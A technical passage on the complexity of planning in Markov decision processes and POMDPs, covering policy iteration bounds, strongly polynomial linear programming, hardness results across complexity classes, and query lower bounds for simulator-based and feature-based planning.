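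The agent gains very little from the detours. In the simplest version of the construction, a detour gives a large reward and an equal penalty two steps later, so the agent gains only because discounting makes the penalty count for slightly less. A counter with 60 digits needs 7,089 states, of which only 961 offer a choice, and its discount factor differs from 1 by less than one part in 10⁴²⁶⁸. Howard's method goes through about 2⁶⁰ policies on this problem. This is consistent with Ye's earlier theorem, because its bound is far larger still with such a discount factor.

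The simplest version uses rewards whose length in bits grows with the number of states, but in another version every reward is a whole number from 0 to 88. The number of rounds grows more slowly in the second version, roughly as an exponential of the fourth root of the number of states, but still faster than any polynomial. In every version, the discount factor approaches 1 exponentially fast.

In a related construction for the long-run average reward, each state has at most four actions, and Howard's method takes exponentially many rounds before even one state reaches its optimal average. This refutes Hansen's conjecture, because the number of state-action pairs is at most four times the number of states. The size of the rewards does matter for the average-reward problem. Howard's method is strongly polynomial if the rewards are non-negative whole numbers whose length in digits grows no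 faster than the logarithm of the number of states.

Dantzig's rule avoids this problem in both settings. Post and Ye's theorem covers the discounted problems, and for average rewards the new paper proves that a version of the rule needs at most on the order of n³M² log²(2n) rounds, where M is the number of state-action pairs. Given the same information, Howard's method switches every state at once to the action that would be best if the other states stayed as they are, whereas Dantzig's rule makes one change and recomputes all the values before the next. The paper calls the resulting gap a price of "algorithmic anarchy", by analogy with the harm to a group when each member acts selfishly.

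In the machine example, making both changes at once was faster, so the example does not show this reversal. A polynomial bound limits how the worst case grows, but it does not mean that the method is fast. For 100 states with two actions each, the expression in the bound for Dantzig's rule exceeds 10¹² before any constant factor, though an actual run may take only a few dozen rounds.

### A strongly polynomial algorithm for every linear program

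After these results, no strongly polynomial algorithm was yet known for MDPs with random transitions and an arbitrary discount factor. A strongly polynomial algorithm for general linear programming would also solve these MDPs, but nobody had found one. The mathematician Steve Smale put the question of whether one exists on his 1998 list of problems for the next century, and Zhong and Ye still described it as open in October 2026.

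OpenAI answered it on 24 November 2026 with *Strongly polynomial linear programming*, which proves that such an algorithm exists. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists this proof among several results on linear programming released at about the same time. It also reports a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player stochastic games with perfect information, which generalise MDPs by letting an opponent control some of the states.

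The new algorithm can be used to find an exactly optimal policy for an MDP in three steps. The first is to write out the linear program, which has n unknowns and nm inequalities. Computing its coefficients takes about n²m multiplications. The second is to solve the program with the new algorithm, whose number of operations is polynomial in the numbers of unknowns and inequalities. The third is to choose, in each state, an action whose inequality holds with equality. The total number of arithmetic operations is therefore polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. The bound is the same for a discount factor of 0.9 and for one that differs from 1 by one part in 10⁴²⁶⁸. Numbers with more digits still make each operation slower, but they no longer raise the bound on the number of operations.

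The result also applies to problems in which the model is uncertain. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only a range of possible rewards and probabilities and wants the policy with the best guaranteed value. For a broad class of these problems, in which linear inequalities describe the ranges separately for each state and action, Zhong and Ye showed how to build a single linear program that gives the exact optimum. With a fixed discount factor, the program has polynomial size and takes a strongly polynomial number of operations to build. They noted that a strongly polynomial algorithm for the full class would imply one for linear programming. Conversely, combining their program with OpenAI's algorithm now gives a strongly polynomial algorithm for the whole class when the discount factor is fixed.

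The theorem changes what is known about the problem, but it does not yet provide a practical way to compute policies. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) adapts a central part of OpenAI's construction to a different problem, so its figures apply to that version rather than to OpenAI's. The adapted method searches for a list of d numbers using a series of probes, whose number grows as d⁶⁰ times a logarithmic factor. With the constants in the paper's proof, a search for three numbers needs more than 10⁵¹ probes. Policy iteration solves the machine, which also has three unknowns, with two evaluations. Researchers often find much faster algorithms once they know that a polynomial one exists.

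### How fast the methods usually are

On the same day, OpenAI also released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which might seem to be bad news for the simplex method. The conjecture held that in any solid with flat faces, a polynomial number of edges is enough to get from any corner to any other. Because it is false, a method that walks along edges from corner to corner needs more than polynomially many steps on some linear programs, even if it takes the shortest route.

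Listed MDPs are not among those programs. Each corner of a listed MDP's program is a policy, and moving along an edge changes the action in one state. Two policies can differ in at most n states, so at most n edges separate any policy from an optimal one. In the 60-digit counter, only 961 states have more than one action, so 961 changes are always enough to reach an optimal policy. Howard's method takes about 10¹⁸ rounds there because its improvement rule doesn't follow such a short route.

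Huiberts gives two reasons why the Hirsch result matters little in practice even for other linear programs. First, the smallest solid that OpenAI constructs has about 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions. Second, real simplex programs don't follow exact corners. Among other tricks, they slightly perturb the limits or costs in the problem. She and her colleagues have proved that simplex methods with perturbed limits run in polynomial time. She told Quanta Magazine that the simplex method, over its nearly 80-year record, "has always run fast, and nobody's seen it not be fast."

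Howard's method also performed well on deterministic problems in a 2004 comparison of algorithms by Ali Dasdan, cited by Asadi and colleagues, even though the best proven upper bound on its running time was exponential. One explanation comes from smoothed analysis, which adds a little random noise to the numbers in a problem and studies how long the algorithm takes on average. Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra proved in 2024 that this average is polynomial for Howard's method on deterministic MDPs. The binary counter is a deterministic MDP, so a little noise in its rewards would normally stop it from counting for long.

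That explanation doesn't extend to every MDP. Miranda Christ and Mihalis Yannakakis showed in 2023 that when transitions are random and the goal is to optimize the long-run average, Howard's method still takes more than polynomial time on some problems even after the noise is added. These problems are specially constructed, and the result doesn't establish how often such problems arise in inventory planning or robotics.

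When every state of an MDP can be listed, finding an optimal policy never requires checking every policy. Howard's method and Dantzig's rule have polynomial guarantees for ordinary discount factors, and linear programming has one for every discount factor. These proven bounds don't reliably predict which method will finish first. Howard's method usually takes a handful of rounds, despite its exponential worst case. The algorithm with the strongest guarantee is too slow for a problem with three unknowns in the form that Lu and colleagues worked out. All these guarantees are polynomial in the number of states, so they help only if that number is manageable.

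## Why exact dynamic programming fails when states multiply

In most real problems, a state is a combination of facts, such as which machines are working and which orders are waiting. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations. Richard Bellman named this growth the "curse of dimensionality" in 1957.

### The size of the table

Value iteration has to store a number for every state. With 30 yes-or-no variables there are about a billion states, and a table of four-byte values takes 4.3 gigabytes, which fits in a laptop's memory. With 40 variables the table takes 4.4 terabytes, and with 60 it takes 4.6 exabytes. At a billion states per second, one sweep takes about a second with 30 variables and 37 years with 60. The policy takes less space than the values, because a choice between two actions needs only one bit per state, but with 60 variables it still takes 144 petabytes.

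A table of transition probabilities is even larger. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) gives the example of ten coins and ten actions, each of which tosses one coin. One sentence describes the problem, but with 1,024 states, the full table needs a probability for every combination of action, current state and next state. That is about 10.5 million numbers, nearly all of them zero.

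A succinct description avoids the table. In the version that Liberatore studies, a state is a setting of the yes-or-no variables, and small logical circuits compute the probabilities and rewards from it. Other researchers use decision trees or networks of variables instead, and converting between these forms lengthens the description at most polynomially.

Even a strongly polynomial algorithm has to work through every state, so a short description of an MDP does not make the earlier algorithms fast. Liberatore argues that MDPs with explicitly listed states look easy partly because the list is so long and running time is measured relative to its length.

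### Policies too long to write down

Some enormous problems have policies that fit on one line, such as "always toss the first coin". But Liberatore proves that some succinct MDPs have no succinct optimal policy, unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is false. A succinct policy could be, for example, a small circuit that takes in the state and returns an action.

The argument relies on a logic problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three variables to have a stated value, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Deciding whether some setting of the variables satisfies every clause is NP-complete.

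With 20 variables there are 9,120 possible three-variable clauses, so 9,120 yes-or-no facts are enough to record any formula built from them. An MDP can have a starting state that records one of these formulas. The agent can take a small sure reward, or it can set the 20 variables one by one and collect a larger reward if every clause holds. The best first action depends on whether the formula is satisfiable, and a single policy has to choose that action for every formula with 20 variables. If optimal policies for these MDPs always had circuits of polynomial size in the number of variables, then so would every problem in NP. The polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP that most theorists expect to keep growing forever, would then collapse to one of its lowest levels.

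Liberatore points out that a policy that is hard to find does not necessarily take a lot of space to write down. For example, no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will ever stop, yet the answer for any given program is a single bit. An agent with limited memory can instead look for the best policy that fits within a given size. Liberatore shows that this limit makes the planning question easier, though the best short policy may be worse than the best policy overall.

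### Dynamic programming over beliefs

A POMDP has infinitely many beliefs, so a table cannot store a value for each one. Dynamic programming still works because the value of a fixed plan is a linear function of the belief.

In the tiger problem, let p be the probability that the tiger is behind the left door. With one step left, opening the left door is worth 10 − 110p, opening the right door is worth 110p − 100, and listening is worth −1. Plotted against p, these values are three straight lines, and the optimal value at any belief is the height of the highest line. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the same holds at every finite horizon. Each plan for the remaining steps gives a line (or a flat surface, with more than two states), so a finite list of plans is enough to compute the optimal value at every belief.

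To extend the list by one step, the planner chooses a first action and then, for each possible observation, one of the previous plans to follow. The number of candidates is therefore

$$\text{actions} \times (\text{previous plans})^{\text{observations}}.$$

If the planner discards nothing, this gives the 3, 27, 2,187 and 14,348,907 policy trees counted earlier for the tiger problem.

Pruning removes every plan that is best at no belief. For example, an agent with two steps left could listen once and then open the door opposite the sound. This plan is worth −7.5 wherever the tiger is, while listening twice is worth −2, so the planner can drop the plan that opens a door. A plan is also useless if one rival beats it at some beliefs and another beats it at the rest. The planner tests for both cases with a small linear program, which finds the belief where the plan has the largest advantage over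 all its rivals. If that advantage is not positive, the planner drops the plan.

Discarding useless plans also reduces the number of longer plans to consider, because a useless plan is never needed as part of a longer one. Whatever belief the agent reaches, some useful plan does at least as well from there. The table gives the plan counts for the tiger problem without discounting, counting plans with identical values once.

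| Steps left | Candidates without pruning | Candidates with pruning | Useful plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |
| 5 | 6.2 × 10¹⁴ | 75 | 9 |

A planner that prunes at every step examines 327 candidates in all to solve the five-step problem for every possible starting belief.

The tiger problem is easy for this method because it has only two observations and few plans survive, but neither is guaranteed in other problems. The number of observations is the exponent in the formula, so if the agent could hear 20 different sounds, five surviving plans would produce about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ candidates at the next step. The planner would have to generate all of these before it could prune any.

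Kaelbling and colleagues describe the witness algorithm, which builds the useful plans directly. For each first action, it starts a list with one plan that is best at some belief. It then looks for a belief at which a plan on the list, changed only in what follows a single observation, would beat every plan found so far. Such a belief is called a "witness" because it shows that the list is incomplete. The algorithm adds the best plan for that belief and repeats the search until no witness is left, which means the list is complete. Its running time is polynomial in the number of useful plans for each first action.

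That number can be exponentially larger than the number of plans that are useful overall, although Kaelbling and colleagues report that this seems rare in practice. A guarantee in terms of the smaller number is probably impossible, because it would imply that randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with only a small chance of missing a yes answer, which few theorists believe.

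### Hardness for every possible algorithm

When one method fails, a better one may still exist. Completeness results apply to all algorithms, including ones not yet invented, but some of these results depend on unproved assumptions. In the table, "listed" means the input includes every state.

| Problem | Horizon | Complexity | Is there a polynomial algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed MDP | finite or discounted | P-complete | yes |
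| Listed POMDP, fixed hidden state, reliable observations | finite | NP-complete | only if P = NP |
| Listed POMDP | shorter than the number of states | PSPACE-complete | only if P = PSPACE |
| Succinct MDP | can be exponentially long | EXPTIME-complete | no |
| Listed team without communication | shorter than the number of states | NEXP-complete | no |
| Succinct POMDP | can be exponentially long | EXPSPACE-complete | no |
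| Listed POMDP | infinite | undecidable | no, and no slower algorithm either |

Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, credit Michael Littman with the result that solving succinct MDPs is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can solve a succinct MDP in exponential time by writing out all 2ⁿ states and solving the resulting listed MDP. Board games show why the problem is also EXPTIME-hard. An example is chess on a very large board, where a few variables per square describe the position but a game can last exponentially many moves. For some games of this kind, deciding whether a player can force a win is EXPTIME-complete. Suppose the agent plays one side, the opponent moves at random, and a counter ends games that go on too long. The agent wins with probability 1 only if its policy beats every reply the opponent could make. An algorithm that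 found optimal policies quickly would therefore solve the game quickly.

This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on any unproven assumption, because P and EXPTIME are provably different. An exponential-time program can simulate any given polynomial-time program and return the opposite answer, so no polynomial-time program can agree with it on every input. But when the horizon is shorter, with the number of steps at most polynomial in the length of the description, the problem is in PSPACE, and Liberatore cites a proof that it is PSPACE-hard.

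For a team of two agents who cannot communicate, Bernstein and colleagues start from the problem of deciding whether a square board can be tiled under rules about which tiles may sit next to each other. The input gives the board's width in binary, so 60 digits can specify a board about 10¹⁸ squares wide.

In this decision problem, each of two agents receives the address of a randomly chosen square, bit by bit, and must then name a tile for it. The agents are penalized if they name different tiles for the same square or clashing tiles for neighbouring squares. Neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they agree on a complete legal tiling beforehand. If no legal tiling exists, every joint policy risks a penalty.

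In the proof, the state cannot store the addresses, because that would take exponentially many states. Bernstein and colleagues instead have the process store one randomly chosen bit of each address. After naming their tiles, the agents must repeat their addresses. As they do, the process computes whether the squares are the same or adjacent. The agents don't know which bit the process will check, so an agent that gives a false address risks a penalty.

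NEXP contains EXPTIME, so again no polynomial algorithm exists. If NEXP is strictly larger than EXPTIME, as theorists believe but have not proved, some of these problems take more than exponential time. The result holds even when the two agents' observations together always reveal the state. In that case, the added difficulty comes entirely from the lack of communication, because agents that could pool their observations at every step would face an ordinary listed MDP, which is in P.

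The short-horizon POMDP problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied is in PSPACE because an algorithm can explore the tree of actions and observations one branch at a time and reuse the memory. The tiger problem's tree is enormous at horizon 20, so exploring it takes a great deal of time, but the algorithm needs little memory because it only has to keep track of 20 levels.

The hardness proof uses formulas stating that there is a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, there is a value of x₃, and so on, for which every clause holds. At the start, one clause is picked at random and hidden from the agent. The agent then chooses x₁, observes a random x₂, chooses x₃ and so on, and it earns a reward if the hidden clause holds. Since the agent does not know which clause was picked, it can be sure of the reward only if its policy satisfies every clause, whatever the random values are.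 There are few states, because each records only the hidden clause, the current variable and whether the clause already holds, and the problem would be easy if the agent could see the clause.

In *Purely Epistemic Markov Decision Processes*, Sabbadin, Lang and Ravoanjanahary asked whether this difficulty depends on a changing world by studying problems in which actions only provide information, as in medical diagnosis or the game of battleships, where the ships do not move. Short-horizon problems of this type remain PSPACE-complete. With perfectly reliable observations, the problem becomes NP-complete. Repeating a reliable test gives no new information, so no branch of the policy needs more steps than one per test plus a final stop. Each answer also divides the remaining possibilities into separate groups, so the number of branches never exceeds the number of states. The policy is then short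 enough to write down and check. Even so, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within any fixed factor of the best.

PSPACE-hardness rules out a polynomial algorithm only if P differs from PSPACE, which nobody has proved. A proof that P differs from NP would be enough, because PSPACE contains NP. But complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* on 3 December 2026 that P versus NP was still open and that he did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Anthropic had proved a related statement in November, VP ≠ VNP, about circuits that can only add and multiply, but Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof does not provide a technique for separating the traditional classes. There is therefore a strong case, but no proof, that short-horizon POMDPs have no fast algorithm, whereas this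 has been proved for succinct MDPs and teams.

**Infinite-horizon POMDPs.** Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide, for every infinite-horizon POMDP, whether some policy achieves more than a given value. Their proof uses machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random after each one. If the symbols are actions and the agent observes nothing useful, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a string. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can always decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. The string can record an ordinary computer program's run, which the machine checks with random tests, so deciding whether such a string exists would reveal whether the program ever stops.

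Undecidability has milder practical consequences when rewards are discounted. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.9, everything after the first 110 steps changes the optimal value by less than 0.01. A planner can therefore compute the value to any accuracy by solving a long enough finite problem, although each extra digit of accuracy requires a longer horizon. It still cannot always decide whether the optimal value exceeds a threshold, because the two may be equal or closer together than any accuracy it has tried. For total reward without discounting, there is no such horizon after which the planner can ignore later rewards.

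The succinct POMDP is hard because it combines a huge number of states with partial observation. Haslum and Jonsson report that it is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. They prove that a related problem, in which the agent observes nothing and knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, is equally hard. The shortest successful plan for that problem may be extremely long, and their upper limit on its length is 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps for n variables.

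### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many lower bounds in computer science rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. Trying every setting of the n variables in a 3-SAT formula takes about 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm that reduces the base of this exponential from 2 to about 1.62. The hypothesis held that better algorithms could not bring the base arbitrarily close to 1. Formally, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

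OpenAI refuted the hypothesis on 26 October 2026. The next day Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input. Both companies supplied proofs in a form that software can check. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes, up to a polynomial factor,

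$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it eventually falls below cn for every constant c. By the end of November there was a simpler refutation as well, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported.

Lower bounds for planning that assume the hypothesis are no longer justified, though they could still be true for other reasons. For instance, planning is NP-complete for an agent that observes nothing. NP-completeness alone suggests only that the time grows faster than any polynomial, and researchers can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that the growth is truly exponential. The results in the table above never depended on the hypothesis. P versus NP remains open because the new running time is still far more than polynomial.

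The refutation also does not speed up any real planner. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the choices in OpenAI's paper that its algorithm runs an exhaustive search on all inputs with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The improvement grows slowly with input size. If we ignore the formula's hidden constant and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is still about 97 percent of n.

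### How much structure helps

Real problems may be easier than these hardness proofs suggest. The proofs concern the worst case, and they use problems, such as tiling puzzles, that are built so that every detail matters. In most situations, most details do not affect most decisions, and a planner that ignores them may never need the full table.

Boutilier and Poole developed a method of this kind for POMDPs and illustrated it with a robot that fetches coffee. Five yes-or-no facts describe the situation: whether the user wants coffee, the user has coffee, it is raining, the robot has an umbrella, and the robot is wet. That makes 32 states and 1,024 transition probabilities per action. But fetching coffee leaves the robot wet only if it was wet before, or if it is raining and the robot has no umbrella. A decision tree with four branches expresses this rule.

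Value functions can be trees too. The reward depends on only three of the five facts, so it has at most eight cases instead of 32. Dynamic programming can then update each case once, however many states it covers. Pruning also takes less computation. The usual linear program for comparing two plans has one unknown per state, but in one of Boutilier and Poole's examples four unknowns are enough, because the plans' values depend on only four combinations of facts.

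The saving tends to shrink as the planner looks further ahead. Rain does not affect the robot's immediate reward, but it affects whether the robot will be wet after the next trip, and being wet affects the reward. With two steps to go, the tree must therefore include rain and the umbrella. If every variable eventually influences every other, the tree can end up with a separate branch for every state.

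Symbolic methods go further by merging identical parts of the tree, which turns it into a decision diagram. Suppose each of Liberatore's ten coins adds 1 to the reward if it shows heads. A tree needs 1,024 branches because every coin affects the reward. A diagram needs only 55 decision nodes and 11 final values, because it merges branches that have the same number of heads so far. If the coins instead add 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, all 1,024 totals are different and the diagram cannot merge any of them. The reward is still easy to write as a sum of ten terms, but a planner needs a different method to exploit that.

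A factory with 20 of the machines from the earlier sections has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, states, but how hard it is to compute the optimal policy depends on the details. If the owner can repair any number of machines at once, the machines do not affect each other, and the optimal policy for one is optimal for each of the 20. If a single crew can repair only one machine per period, the owner has to choose which to repair, and the problem no longer splits into 20 parts. But because the machines are identical, only the numbers of good, worn and broken machines matter. There are 231 possible combinations of these numbers and four actions (repair a good, worn or broken machine, or repair none), so value iteration is still easy. If each machine earned a different amount, the owner would need to know which machines were broken, not just how many.

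Exact methods of this kind therefore work well when most facts are irrelevant, when parts of the problem don't interact or when many parts are interchangeable. The EXPTIME result means that no such method can keep every succinct problem small, and a slight change to a realistic problem can make one fail. Planners often settle for approximate structure instead, treating states with close values as the same. If each sweep of value iteration replaces values within 0.1 of each other with their midpoint, it adds an error of at most 0.05. These errors add up to at most 0.5 in the long run with a discount factor of 0.9, but they can reach 5 with one of 0.99.

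## How many simulator queries a good policy needs

The hardness results above count computing steps, and some of them hold only if complexity classes such as P and PSPACE differ. Query bounds count how often a planner has to query a simulator for the result of a given action in a given state. However much it computes, a planner can't work out what happens in a part of the problem it has never queried. A lower bound on queries therefore applies to computers of any speed. It would still hold if P = NP were proved, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis did not affect it.

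These bounds apply only when the planner treats the simulator as a black box. A planner that could read the simulator's code might learn from one line what would otherwise take millions of queries. The bounds also don't count the computation needed to process the answers, so a problem that needs few queries can still take a lot of computing time.

### A reward hidden in a tree

Suppose an agent makes H decisions in a row, choosing among A actions each time, and every sequence of actions leads to a different final state. The possible sequences form a tree with Aᴴ leaves. One leaf has a reward of 1, and every other reward is 0. The planner knows everything except which leaf has the reward. Kearns and colleagues use such a tree, with two actions, to show that planning can require exponentially many queries.

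Queries about states above the leaves are useless, because the planner can predict the answers. A query about a leaf either finds the reward or rules out that one leaf. Let k be the number of leaves, and suppose the reward is equally likely to be at any of them. The planner then has a 1/k chance of finding it on the first query, a 1/k chance of finding it on the second, and so on. After k − 1 failures, it knows the answer without asking again. The average number of queries is

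$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + (k-1) + (k-1)}{k} = \frac{k+1}{2} - \frac{1}{k}.$$

Every order of checking the leaves has this average, so choosing the order at random does not help. For any method, at least one leaf must also take this many queries or more on average. With two actions and a depth of 20, there are 1,048,576 leaves, and the planner needs about 524,000 queries on average.

According to RL Theory's lecture notes *Limits of query-efficient planning*, a method that succeeds with probability p still needs at least p times as many queries as one that always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away is worth 0.12 at the start. To guarantee a value within 0.06 of that, the agent must reach the right leaf about half the time, which takes about 262,000 queries. If the agent plans afresh at each of the 20 steps, it can spread these queries out,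 but at least one step must use 13,000 or more on average.

The search is long because nothing along the path shows where the reward is. If every correct turn also gave a small reward, the planner could test one action at each level and find the leaf with 20 queries.

### Sampling every state

The tree has about twice as many states as leaves, so the number of queries is exponential in the depth but not in the number of states. In general, a planner that can list the states of an MDP can find a good policy with a polynomial number of queries.

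Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the most direct method. The planner makes the same number of queries about every pair of state and action, and uses the observed frequencies as estimates of the transition probabilities. It then solves the estimated MDP, for instance by policy iteration, and adopts the resulting policy. With n states and m actions, the total number of queries it needs is, up to a constant and logarithmic factors,

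$$\frac{nm}{(1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2},$$

where γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest acceptable loss of value from any starting state. The rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the planner knows them in advance. The guarantee holds with high probability, and making failure rarer adds only a logarithmic factor.

No method can succeed on every MDP with far fewer queries. If a method makes fewer queries than a small constant times this expression, there is an MDP on which it has at least a 25 percent chance of losing more than ε. This lower bound requires a discount factor γ of at least 2/3, at least 16 state-action pairs, and an ε below 1/(32(1 − γ)). *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar and Munos, 2012) gave the first matching bounds, for estimating the optimal action values. Early proofs that the direct method also gives a good policy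 worked only for very large samples. Later proofs covered every sample size but required adding small random amounts to the rewards. Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that this was unnecessary.

For 100 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the expression equals 400/(0.001 × 0.01), or 4 × 10⁷ queries, which is 100,000 for each pair of state and action. A simulator that answers a billion queries a second would take 0.04 seconds. With 30 yes-or-no variables and the same four actions, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁴ queries, which would take five days. With 60 variables, the queries would take about 15 million years.

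A small example from the lower-bound proof shows where the exponents come from. In one state, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step and stays there with probability p. Otherwise it moves permanently to a state where the reward is always 0. The value of the first state is 1/(1 − γp), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, this value is 7.50 if p is 96.3 percent and 7.73 if p is 96.7 percent. To estimate the value to within 0.1, the planner must therefore tell these two probabilities apart, and doing so correctly nine times out of ten takes about 11,000 queries.

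In general, the difference in p that the planner has to detect is proportional to (1 − γ)²ε, and the variance of a single sample is proportional to 1 − γ. The number of samples needed is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the difference, which gives 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). For this example the expression gives 100,000 rather than 11,000 because it leaves out the constants, so it is more useful for estimating how the number of queries grows than for predicting the exact number.

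The planner can find a good policy without learning the model accurately. Thirty binary variables give about a billion states, so 100,000 samples of one action can reach only a tiny fraction of them. But the planner only needs to estimate the average value of the next state, and a sample can do that well even if it misses most of the possible states.

### Planning only for the present state

The board game Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), so no planner can sample all of them. Sparse sampling, a method from Kearns and colleagues, avoids this problem by choosing an action only for the agent's current state.

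The planner queries each action C times from the current state. It does the same from every next state it receives, down to depth H, and counts all later rewards as zero. It then works back up the tree, estimating the value of each action as its reward plus the discounted average value of its C sampled next states, and the value of each state as that of its best action. Finally, it returns the action with the highest estimate at the current state.

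For example, suppose Sam decides each weekend whether to party or relax, with a discount factor of 0.8, and is currently healthy. A planner that uses three samples per action and a depth of two makes 6 + 36 = 42 queries. The three samples for partying might be healthy, healthy and sick, and those for relaxing might all be healthy. With one weekend left, the best action earns 10 if Sam is healthy and 2 if Sam is sick. The planner's estimates are therefore 10 + 0.8 × (10 + 10 + 2)/3 = 15.87 for partying and 7 + 0.8 × 10 = 15 for relaxing, so Sam parties. This is the right choice, since the true values are 16.08 and 14.68. But with so few samples, the estimate for relaxing is higher about 19 percent of the time.

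The method makes about (AC)ᴴ queries for A actions. This number does not depend on the number of states, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. As in value iteration, discounting keeps errors from building up without limit. If the estimates at one level are off by at most e, and sampling adds an error of at most λ, the estimates one level up are off by at most γ(λ + e).

The guaranteed version still needs far too many queries to be practical. For four actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.1, the formulas in Kearns and colleagues' theorem give a depth of 101 and about 9 × 10¹² samples per action. A single decision would then take about 10¹³⁶⁸ queries, whereas roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ are enough to compute a complete policy for a problem with 30 yes-or-no variables. The theorem matters because it proves that the number of queries needed for a decision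 need not depend on the number of states.

In practice, a planner can use a smaller tree and give up the guarantee. Kearns and colleagues suggest several other savings:

- The planner can take fewer samples at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors less important. One such scheme reduces the running time to about the square root of the original.
- It can merge branches that reach the same state at the same depth. If the agent can reach only a few states, the tree then stays narrow.
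- If it has a rough estimate of the values, it can use this at the bottom of the tree instead of zeros.

None of these removes the exponential dependence on the horizon in general, and the hidden-reward tree shows that no method can. With a discount factor of 0.9, halving the acceptable error ε makes rewards six or seven steps further away matter, which multiplies the number of leaves in a two-action tree by about 96. The lower bound is still much smaller than the number of queries sparse sampling makes. For a fixed discount factor, the bound grows as a fixed power of 1/ε, while in sparse sampling the exponent grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. Kearns and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could close this gap.

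### When good features do not help

Planners often have some idea of what makes a situation valuable. A chess player can estimate the value of a position by adding up the values of the pieces. Similarly, a planner can describe each pair of state and action with d numbers, called features, and assume that the optimal value of the action is a weighted sum of them. It then has only d weights to find, however many states there are. About d observations of optimal values would be enough to find them, but a simulator returns only rewards and next states.

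In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020), Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved that such a planner can need exponentially many queries even if the weighted sum is exactly right everywhere. The number is exponential in the number of features or in the horizon, whichever gives the smaller bound.

The proof uses the fact that d-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, even though at most d can be exactly so. For example, 1,769 dimensions have room for a million vectors of length 1 with the inner product of any two between −0.25 and 0.25, and twice as many dimensions have room for a trillion. In the hard problems, each action has its own vector, and one secret action is the best in every state. The unknown weights point in the direction of that action's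 vector. The other actions' vectors are nearly at right angles to it, so their values give very little information about which action is best.

The planner could try the actions one by one in the first state, but there are exponentially many. It could also study the random rewards at the last step, whose averages depend slightly on the secret action. But this dependence gets weaker by a constant factor with every step away from the start, so detecting it through the noise at the last step takes exponentially many queries.

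Features that are only approximately right can cause trouble even when there is just one decision. The lecture notes from RL Theory consider features that approximate the action values of every policy to within an error of η. Known methods can efficiently find a policy whose loss is about √d × η, multiplied by a factor that depends on the discount factor. To guarantee a loss of ε, however, any planner needs at least about

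$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{32}\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\eta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\right)$$

queries on some problem, up to a constant factor. With 10,000 features that are accurate to 0.01, this is about 270,000 queries for a loss of 0.05 and about 10³⁴ for a loss of 0.02. In the proof, only one of a huge number of actions has a reward. The nearly perpendicular vectors provide features that are accurate enough to meet the condition but too vague to identify that action. With a small, fixed number of actions, a similar argument works for the hidden-reward tree.

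### Assumptions that restore a polynomial cost

Some stronger assumptions do make features useful. The table shows what a planner with a simulator can achieve when the features are exact. In the rows with "many" actions, the number of actions grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of features or the square root of the horizon, whichever is smaller.

| What the features represent | Number of actions | Other conditions | Are polynomially many queries enough? |
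|---|---|---|---|
| Action values of every policy | any | none | yes |
| Optimal action values | any | transitions and rewards not random | yes |
| Optimal action values | fixed | transitions not random | yes |
| Optimal action values | many | transitions not random | no |
| Optimal state values | fixed | none | yes |
| Optimal state values | many | none | no |
| Optimal state and action values, in all states | any | planner has all the features in advance | yes |
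| Optimal state and action values, in reachable states only | many | planner has all the features in advance | no |

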